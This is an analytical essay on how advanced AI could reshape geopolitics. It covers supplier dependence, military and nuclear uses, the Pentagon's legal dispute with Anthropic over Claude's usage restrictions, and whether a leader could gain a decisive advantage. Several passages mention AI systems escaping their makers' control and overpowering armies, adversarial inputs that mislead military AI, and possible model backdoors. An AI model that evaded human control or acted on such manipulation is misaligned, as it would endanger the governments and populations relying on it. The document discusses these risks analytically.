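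A foreign ministry that buys a complete package would find it hard to switch suppliers, because it would have to replace the chips, models and software together. That gives Washington influence, but it also gives cautious buyers a reason to mix suppliers. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply for support for single deals without offering the full package, which should produce less dependence. Even before that change, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had criticised the programme for approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. If this criticism is right, the government is spending diplomatic effort on influence it would have gained without that effort.

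In its policy document, China promises to treat AI as an international public good, support open-source models and help poorer countries build their own capabilities. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, so downloadable models create less dependence than rented ones, although the country may still want the next version. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which could end this difference. The United States is dependent too, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

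### Dependence and simultaneous failure

A society can come to depend on its own AI almost as much as on a foreign supplier's. Suppose an agency with 100 staff hands 90% of its work to AI and keeps ten people for the rest. If the AI stops, those ten can do at most a tenth of the previous work, and less if they never learned the other jobs. Hiring the others back takes months, and after a few years they may have lost the skills. The agency could keep more staff and make them practise, but it would lose part of the saving that led it to adopt AI.

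The danger increases when many organisations use the same model. If 20 electricity companies each used a different AI system that failed at random on 1% of days, three or more would fail on the same day only about once in three years, and the others could usually help. If all 20 used the same model, and it failed everywhere at once on 1% of days, the whole country would lose its supply three or four times a year. Each company would fail just as often on average in both cases, so none would have a strong reason of its own to choose a different model.

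Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Even without an update, identical copies of an AI model could all make the same mistake in an unusual situation, and people might not notice at first because the systems would still appear to be working.

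Relying on a few suppliers has advantages. A large supplier can afford better security than a small water company, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers once someone finds it. Governments could require critical services to keep a second system from another company, but that costs money and may mean using a weaker model. The second system may also give less protection than it seems to, because models trained on similar data can share the same weaknesses.

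Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Nearly every link has to improve before the economy grows much faster, but an attacker only has to break one. AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made the average person noticeably richer.

### Job losses and unrest

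Large job losses could weaken a country by dividing its politics and making it harder to pay for defence or keep to a policy. Anthropic counts political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts in the competition with China, but does not discuss it further in its paper. Pruet and colleagues mention shocks to employment in a single sentence. China's State Council wants AI to fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and it wants officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. Protecting jobs may conflict with its wish for rapid adoption, and a government that fears unrest may accept slower growth.

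As long as an economy needs tasks that only people can do, these weak links give workers some protection, because the tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. This does not help people who lose their jobs and cannot learn to do one of the remaining tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the essential work and wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If that cost kept falling, people without savings or government support could become poorer even as their country became much richer.

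### Whether wealth brings peace

More wealth could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues, who mostly stress the dangers of AI, write that growth could ease tensions and encourage liberalisation, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. Countries that can make what they need have less reason to seize land or oil fields, and rich countries have more to lose from war. Invaders might also gain less from conquest, since staff could erase a data centre's models before it was captured. AI could help governments monitor arms agreements, and might reduce the misunderstandings that lead to some wars.

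This argument is strongest if countries grow at similar rates. A government that fears attack also cares about its strength relative to its rivals, and Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. If one country's economy grows 5% a year and another's grows 2%, the first doubles in size relative to the second in about 24 years. If the rates are 20% and 5%, this takes about five years. The slower country grows faster in the second case than in the first, but its leaders have far less time to adapt or negotiate before the balance changes.

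Sharing the gains could reduce that danger. If the leading country sold its AI widely and on terms that buyers trusted, other countries could grow at a similar pace and would have less reason to fear it. But the leader would give up some of its relative strength, and buyers would have to believe that it would not cut them off in a dispute.

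## Superhuman systems in armed forces

The United States and China are both bringing large AI models into their armed forces. American officials have confirmed using AI in a war, while most of what outsiders know about Chinese military AI comes from procurement notices, research papers and accusations.

### American use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for important national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and for new models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

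The military's most widely available AI tools are for unclassified work. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for such tools (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's product had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Records of the OpenAI contract, which The Intercept sued to obtain, show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Commercial chatbots refuse to answer many questions about weapons, so a military buyer has an obvious reason to ask for this. The request does not show how often OpenAI's product refuses.

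The US military has confirmed using AI in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a March 2026 memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, about the use of Anthropic's technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. Neither statement specifies what the AI did.

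### Chinese use

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) aims for "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics. China's statements of intent include its 2019 defence white paper, which described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and an October 2022 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the country would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

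The firmer evidence includes a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco presented in February 2025. It runs on a DeepSeek model and can carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters ("Robot dogs and AI drone swarms", October 2025). The launch doesn't prove that any unit has the vehicle. Reuters also found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek, and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. A tender is better evidence of what a unit wants than of what it has, since the unit may never buy the system, or may find that it doesn't work.

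An unnamed American official went further in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. That remains an allegation. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a PLA laboratory could use one without the company's help or knowledge, and a tender that names DeepSeek is weak evidence that the company cooperates. The PLA publishes less than the Pentagon and faces no lawsuits from journalists, so it may be using much more AI than outsiders can document.

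### Cyber operations

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The National Security Agency, which runs much of American electronic espionage, soon began deploying it too, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

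The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The jump in exploitation matters to armed forces because turning a flaw into a dependable way into a system has usually taken scarce specialists. If AI can do that work, a state with few specialists could attack many more targets.

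A seven-month lead is short, though, and if the trend continued, other developers would catch up by about the end of 2026. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

An AI better than any human hacker could run thousands of intrusions at once and change its approach inside each network as the defenders reacted. It would still need a way in, and the most sensitive military networks are not connected to the internet. Commanders would also have trouble relying on such an attack. A missile crew can test its weapon on a range, but rehearsing a cyberattack on the enemy's real air defence network risks revealing it, and a single software update may fix the vulnerability before the attack begins.

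Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, but they then have to fix them. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% had been fixed. Warships and aircraft take longer to update than websites, so better hacking AI probably helps attackers first, even if it eventually makes everyone's software safer.

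### Intelligence and targeting

Maven, the American system that outsiders know best, combines images and other intelligence on one map and suggests possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, studies its use by an Army corps. With Maven, about 20 people could match the output of the targeting team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A person would still make the final decision, but would often have time only to agree with the system's suggestion.

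Few intelligence services can examine more than a fraction of what they collect. A system better than any analyst could read every intercepted message in every language, compare it with every satellite picture, and notice when a unit's fuel deliveries no longer match its declared position. The same ability would let a government watch its own population far more closely, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

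Even a superhuman AI can't supply facts that no sensor recorded. A general who moves troops under cover, keeps the radios off and sends orders by motorcycle leaves little for an AI to analyse. An enemy can also plant false evidence, and a system that draws conclusions from tiny clues may be fooled by ones that a human analyst would have overlooked. Today's models have the simpler problem of misreading images, which are the starting point for much targeting. Visual perception caused most of the errors that leading models made on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

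### Planning and command

In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a set of AI agents that help staff in the Indo-Pacific and European commands draft and test plans. Reuters reported that researchers at China's Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The quality of the assessments depends on the assumptions about how the enemy would fight.

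An AI system better than any staff officer could plan a whole campaign, including the supply of spare parts, and revise the plan whenever conditions changed, such as when a bridge was destroyed. This might especially help countries with inexperienced officers. China last fought a major war in 1979, and good AI planners could partly make up for its officers' lack of combat experience. Small countries could gain even more, since they can't afford large staffs.

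Physical work would limit how much AI could speed up military operations, as it does in the economy. If an attack takes 20 hours to plan and 10 more to move the fuel and troops, it would still take 10 hours if AI planned it instantly.

Nobody can check a war plan in advance the way a computer checks a proof, because wars are rare and differ from one another, and a plan that works in simulation may only have exploited a mistake in the simulation. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. A tactical nuclear weapon was used in 95% of the games. The games had no real victims, and Payne's rules offered nuclear use as one option among many, so the result isn't a forecast of how AI would advise a president, but it is a reason for a president to ask how an AI adviser was tested.

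### Nuclear warning and command

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and the satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

Better AI could cut the number of such errors. But nuclear attacks are so unlikely on any ordinary day that even an excellent system's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose that a system never misses an attack. If a is the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

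chance that an alarm is real = a / (a + f(1 − a))

The figures for a in the table are only illustrations.

| False alarms | Calm period, attack chance one in a million per day | Crisis, attack chance one in 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| One in 100,000 days | 9% | 99% |

In calm times, ten out of eleven alarms from the better system would still be false. The officers on duty, however, might never have seen it make a mistake, and would find it harder than Petrov did to disbelieve an alarm. Crises also bring exercises, jamming and deliberate deception, all of which cause false alarms. If false alarms became 100 times as common, the 99% figure for a crisis would fall back to 50%.

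The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The 2024 statement is narrower, because a government could comply with it while AI produced the warning, the assessment and the list of options. Neither statement includes a means of verification, and Russia joined neither.

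Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership, as a precedent for automation, although by most accounts it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Weaker states that are losing ground might find automation especially attractive. A government may see an automatic response as safer than waiting for a person if it believes that an enemy could kill its leaders in the first minutes, or that AI could help the enemy find and destroy most of its missiles.

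### How AI could change a crisis

AI that speeds up military decisions is most dangerous when both sides have it and each fears moving second. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, John F. Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for most of a week. Many of them first favoured air strikes, and they settled on a naval blockade only after several days. With an AI that produced good options in an hour, Kennedy could still have taken days to decide. But if he had believed that Moscow had a similar system and would act on it by evening, he might have felt that he had to choose within the hour.

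Leaders may find it just as hard to judge the quality of the advice. They can question a general's reasoning and remember the general's past mistakes. A system far better than any general might give reasons too complex to follow, or simple ones that were not the real basis of its conclusion. Overruling it would look reckless if it had been right a hundred times, even though the current case might be unlike all of those. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's argument that AI which expected opponents to act rationally might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also cite James Johnson, who warns that military AI will inherit the biases of the states and designers that produce its data.

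An adversary could exploit that trust. Frontier models are still vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, so a state could try to deceive its rival's AI instead of its rival's officers. A third country that wanted a war between two others could do the same with forged videos or messages. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its command network.

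The two sides may also disagree about who is stronger. A satellite can count missile silos, but not the quality of a model or how well an army uses it. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why this is dangerous. Imagine that states A and B are quarrelling over something they could divide. A puts its own chance of winning a war at p(A), while B puts A's chance at p(B). Fighting would cost them c(A) and c(B), as shares of what is at stake. A will reject any deal that gives it less than p(A) − c(A), and B will reject any that gives A more than p(B) + c(B). A deal that both prefer to war therefore exists only if

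p(A) − p(B) ≤ c(A) + c(B)

Suppose war would do each side damage worth 10% of what is in dispute. If both put A's chance of winning at 60%, they can agree on any deal that gives A between 50% and 70%. But if A's AI estimates that chance at 75% and B's AI estimates it at 45%, A will insist on at least 65% and B will offer at most 55%. Nuclear war would be so destructive that even a large disagreement should leave room for a deal. The danger is greater for smaller clashes, which may do more damage than the two sides expect.

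The same inequality helps to explain the hope that AI could prevent wars. Better analysis on both sides should bring p(A) and p(B) closer together. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. It could remind a frightened cabinet that a missile test was announced last month, or explain how the cabinet's own troop movements look to its rival. These benefits depend on both sides having much the same facts. A state that has secretly broken into its rival's networks has a good reason to be confident but can't reveal it without losing the access, so superhuman analysis on both sides would leave their estimates as far apart as before.

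### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company says its government customers gave only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

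The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon demanded the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. The Pentagon held that the law and its own chain of command should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto.

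On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy, although the second implied that the Pentagon could not do without it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The following afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

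In his March 2 memo, Michael made the security case, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

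Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two supply chain laws, Lawfare explained. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27 on nearly every claim. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, though the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another company.

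Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had backed the government in a brief to the appeals court in Washington.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the designation during the case, citing the active military conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the label in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On September 25 the court upheld it, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply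 chain risk label on Anthropic*). The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fell within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

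The two courts applied different laws and considered different kinds of influence. Lin looked mainly at what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it, which was nothing. The majority in Washington counted what the company had already done during training. Both can be right about the facts. On Lin's account, at least one of the refusals had an ordinary explanation, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer shapes its model in training and no test can yet guarantee that a model will behave in war as it did in the laboratory.

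The ruling worries other suppliers. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

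Whatever the courts decide, a state that depends on a private company's model will want to know who can influence that model. It could buy from several companies, though it would sometimes have to use a weaker model, or train its own, which few defence ministries have the staff or chips to do. The PLA has less of this problem with models it can download, because their makers can't withdraw them, but it would still have to trust the behaviour they learned in training. Changing suppliers also takes time, and Trump allowed six months for phasing out Claude. At the recent pace, the length of software task that the best models can do more than triples in six months, so an army that spent that time replacing one model with an equally good one would end up well behind a rival that had upgraded.

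## Whether the first to build it gains a decisive advantage

Better AI would make a country stronger, but analysts disagree about whether it could let one country dominate all the rest. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to overpower all others without unacceptable losses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the leader to be able to keep its position indefinitely. A country that could defeat all others for six months, until its rivals caught up, would meet the first definition but not the second.

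The argument that the first to build superintelligence would gain such an advantage has five premises:

1. AI takes over AI research.
2. A small lead in AI then grows into a large one.
3. The leader quickly turns its better AI into weapons and industrial production.
4. These defeat a rival's defences, including its nuclear forces.
5. The leader stays in control of its own AI.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

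Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 essay series. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress became explosive. He also thought the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", even if the rival had nuclear weapons.

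*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of superiority. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most contests, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but the rivals would keep a working nuclear deterrent. Under a "strategic monopoly", that deterrent would fail too. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against a nuclear-armed country.

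### The three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine accept all five premises. They expect the winner to be able to stop every other AI programme, by threats or force, and so make its lead permanent.

Believers in the extinction doctrine agree that progress will be fast and that a superintelligence could overpower any army. But they expect its makers to lose control of it, so the AI would win instead of the country that built it. Believers in the replacement doctrine hold a wider range of views. They expect AI to take over some or most human work, perhaps with fast growth and great inequality, but they don't expect it to produce weapons that would let one country defeat all others.

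Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They describe how automated AI research could lead to a strategic monopoly, but they also think that losing control of such research is "highly likely and the default" if people let it run at full speed. Citing them as a reason to race leaves out that warning. Aschenbrenner does want the United States and its allies to win, and he wants them to use their lead to offer China a deal. They would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

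### The arithmetic of a six-month lead

AI already carries out much of the work of AI research, but people still choose nearly all the goals, which is the best objection to the first premise. Even if people kept choosing them, though, AI might speed up progress a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which together would do as much thinking as a million people. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the old pace.

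According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in dominance think that any gap could then only grow. This does not follow from automation alone. If both sides' capability doubles at the same steady rate, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple. With a lead of L months and a doubling time of d months,

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
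|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

METR's time horizon for software tasks has recently doubled every 3.6 months, the rate in the middle row. If progress sped up until capability doubled monthly, a leader six months ahead would go from 3.2 times the follower's capability to 64 times, even though the follower would still reach each stage six months after the leader. If progress then slowed, as Ord expects it eventually will, the multiple would shrink again. The leader would be far superior for only a limited period, and to stay ahead it would have to use that period to stop the follower.

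Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. China might also choose to let the Americans develop the technology first and count on making better use of the results, as Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

A stolen model, however, goes out of date. If capability doubles yearly, a three-month-old copy is only slightly behind. If it doubles monthly, the leader's current model is eight times as capable as that copy, and the thief has to steal again to catch up. A thief also needs chips. Shortages would slow the leader, whose experiments and customers compete for the same machines, but they could hurt a follower with fewer chips even more, because it could run fewer copies of whatever it stole.

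### Why 64 times the capability is not 64 times the power

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a 64-fold increase takes less than two years. By that estimate, today's best models have more than 64 times the effective compute of the best models from two years ago, yet no country has become helpless because it lacks them. A future 64-fold increase might have effects that past ones did not, but its size alone is no reason to expect them.

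Industry also grows much more slowly than software. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the number of highly automated factories might double every two and a half years. At that rate, a country that started six months before its rival would have only about 15% more factories.

Military power also depends on the opponent. In 1991 an American-led coalition with far better technology routed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, but Iraq could not threaten to destroy an American city. North Korea probably can today. In another chapter of the same volume, Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of America's population, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. It is still quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which they bid by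 accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

### OpenAI's account of how AI could change the balance of power

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask what governments would need to know to judge whether anyone will gain a decisive advantage. They do not predict the answer, and none of the 18 experts and officials they interviewed claimed to be able to predict the future. The paper covers three ways AI could alter relations between states: by changing what deters an attack, which resources a country needs, and how well it understands its rivals.

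Its main thought experiment supposes that research on detecting submarines goes ten times faster from 2030, and applies this to the American plan to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected by the time that submarine retired.

Pruet and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, which could detect a submarine's metal hull. But the superconductors have to be kept very cold, which makes the sensors awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

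Scientists also disagree about how much AI will speed up their work. The paper cites the hope of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but it also cites a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could make good predictions from wrong theories, and so keep researchers attached to those theories for longer. The thought experiment shows how badly a long procurement plan could turn out if science accelerated, but not that the leader could fill the oceans with the new sensors by 2040.

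The value of a lead depends on capability thresholds, levels at which AI suddenly allows something new. A small lead brings a small benefit if AI improves gradually as developers add resources, but it could bring a large one if AI's abilities jump. Pruet and colleagues are especially interested in a case between these, which they call "spiky AI": AI with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields, such as hacking.

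Military planning illustrates how a small gain in AI capability could bring a sudden jump in advantage. Some moves, such as shifting an army's supplies to the wrong place, look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. If the trouble appears at the twelfth step, an opponent who can see fourteen steps ahead can lure a planner who sees only ten into making the move. If both could see at least twelve, a four-step lead would not help the opponent set this trap. So a modest lead could win a battle and a huge one could be useless, depending on where the threshold lies. Frontier models have also tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first developer to cross one threshold will probably be the first to cross many.

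The paper discusses resource dependence mostly in terms of compute. If important thresholds require far more compute than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries would risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If the thresholds require little compute, small groups might develop dangerous weapons. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If training runs keep growing at the historical rate of four to five times a year, developers would reach that size in about five years.

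But having more compute does not automatically make a country more powerful. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to generate several times the text of all the books in history each day. They thought this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models weren't good enough or because people had not learned to use them, much as factory owners at first simply swapped their central steam engines for electric motors.

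The arguments about diffusion, or how fast an advantage spreads to others, give some support to both sides. Few countries make frontier models, but many groups are not far behind. A rival's AI might also discover a secret independently if the secret is a fact about mathematics or nature. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret, but outside researchers found it within a few years. However, an AI could make a discovery inside a data centre without any activity visible to spy satellites, and a rival cannot begin to counter a new weapon it doesn't know about.

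OpenAI's paper argues that governments need information from AI companies, and the company has an interest in persuading them of this. But a company trying to exaggerate its importance would be unlikely to write so much about what its technology might fail to do.

### From designs to weapons

The main objection to the idea that the leader could arm itself quickly is that manufacturing and testing are slow. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms far more effective. Someone still has to build the factories, find suppliers and settle thousands of small decisions that people and departments disagree about. The armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. A follower could do much of this work at the same time as the leader, especially if it started with more factories.

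Aschenbrenner replies that robots would take over the factories too. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he imagines robots making thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent has. That would remove many human delays, but the first generation of robot factories would take years to build. A cyberweapon avoids this delay because it is only software. A short lead could therefore matter much more in hacking than in shipbuilding, which makes subnuclear dominance easier to imagine than a strategic monopoly.

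### Finding every submarine and missile launcher

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Fearon argues that AI could eliminate it only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. If the attacker has a chance p of destroying each of n targets, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of destroying all of them is p^n.

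| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The results would not really be independent, since one undiscovered fault in the tracking system could spare many targets, and one excellent method might find them all. But the table gives an idea of the accuracy an attacker would need. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by 80,000 Hours with his co-author Nikita Lalwani, said that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missing one submarine would probably ruin any victory.

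Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes less noise than its surroundings. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has noticed the other. An attacker would have to find and track every submarine on patrol, then sink them all within minutes of each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites.

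*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country with a large AI lead might find and track submarines by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the slight surface wakes of moving submarines. Satellites with lasers would look for stationary ones, down to about 200 metres and only in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite would keep losing their targets, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines.

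The defender could respond cheaply by playing recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers, or by keeping its real submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships could protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy navy couldn't reach them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

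China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them in satellite pictures, and an approximate location would be enough, because an attacker could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. But the defender can try to undo each reduction in the search area, and it doesn't need advanced AI to do so. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, and drive the real ones at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could also shoot down some of the satellites.

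A cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate while the attacker searched for the other side's weapons. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Every British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told its commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, so an attacker that cut communications could still be hit by British missiles.

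Planners could not rehearse such a strike against the real targets, so they would have to rely on simulations. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

### Building a leak-proof missile defence

The attacker might not have to destroy everything if it could shoot down whatever the defender launched. A missile from Russia or China takes less than 30 minutes to reach the United States and travels at about 20 times the speed of sound. A missile defence system would have to track perhaps hundreds of them, tell warheads from decoys and hit each warhead in time. Winter-Levy estimated that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

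If 300 warheads were launched and missile defence stopped 95% of them, 15 would get through. If a first strike had already destroyed all but 15, the same defence would have a 46% chance of stopping all 15. Combining a first strike with missile defence is much more likely to succeed than either alone, but still leaves a roughly even chance of losing at least one city.

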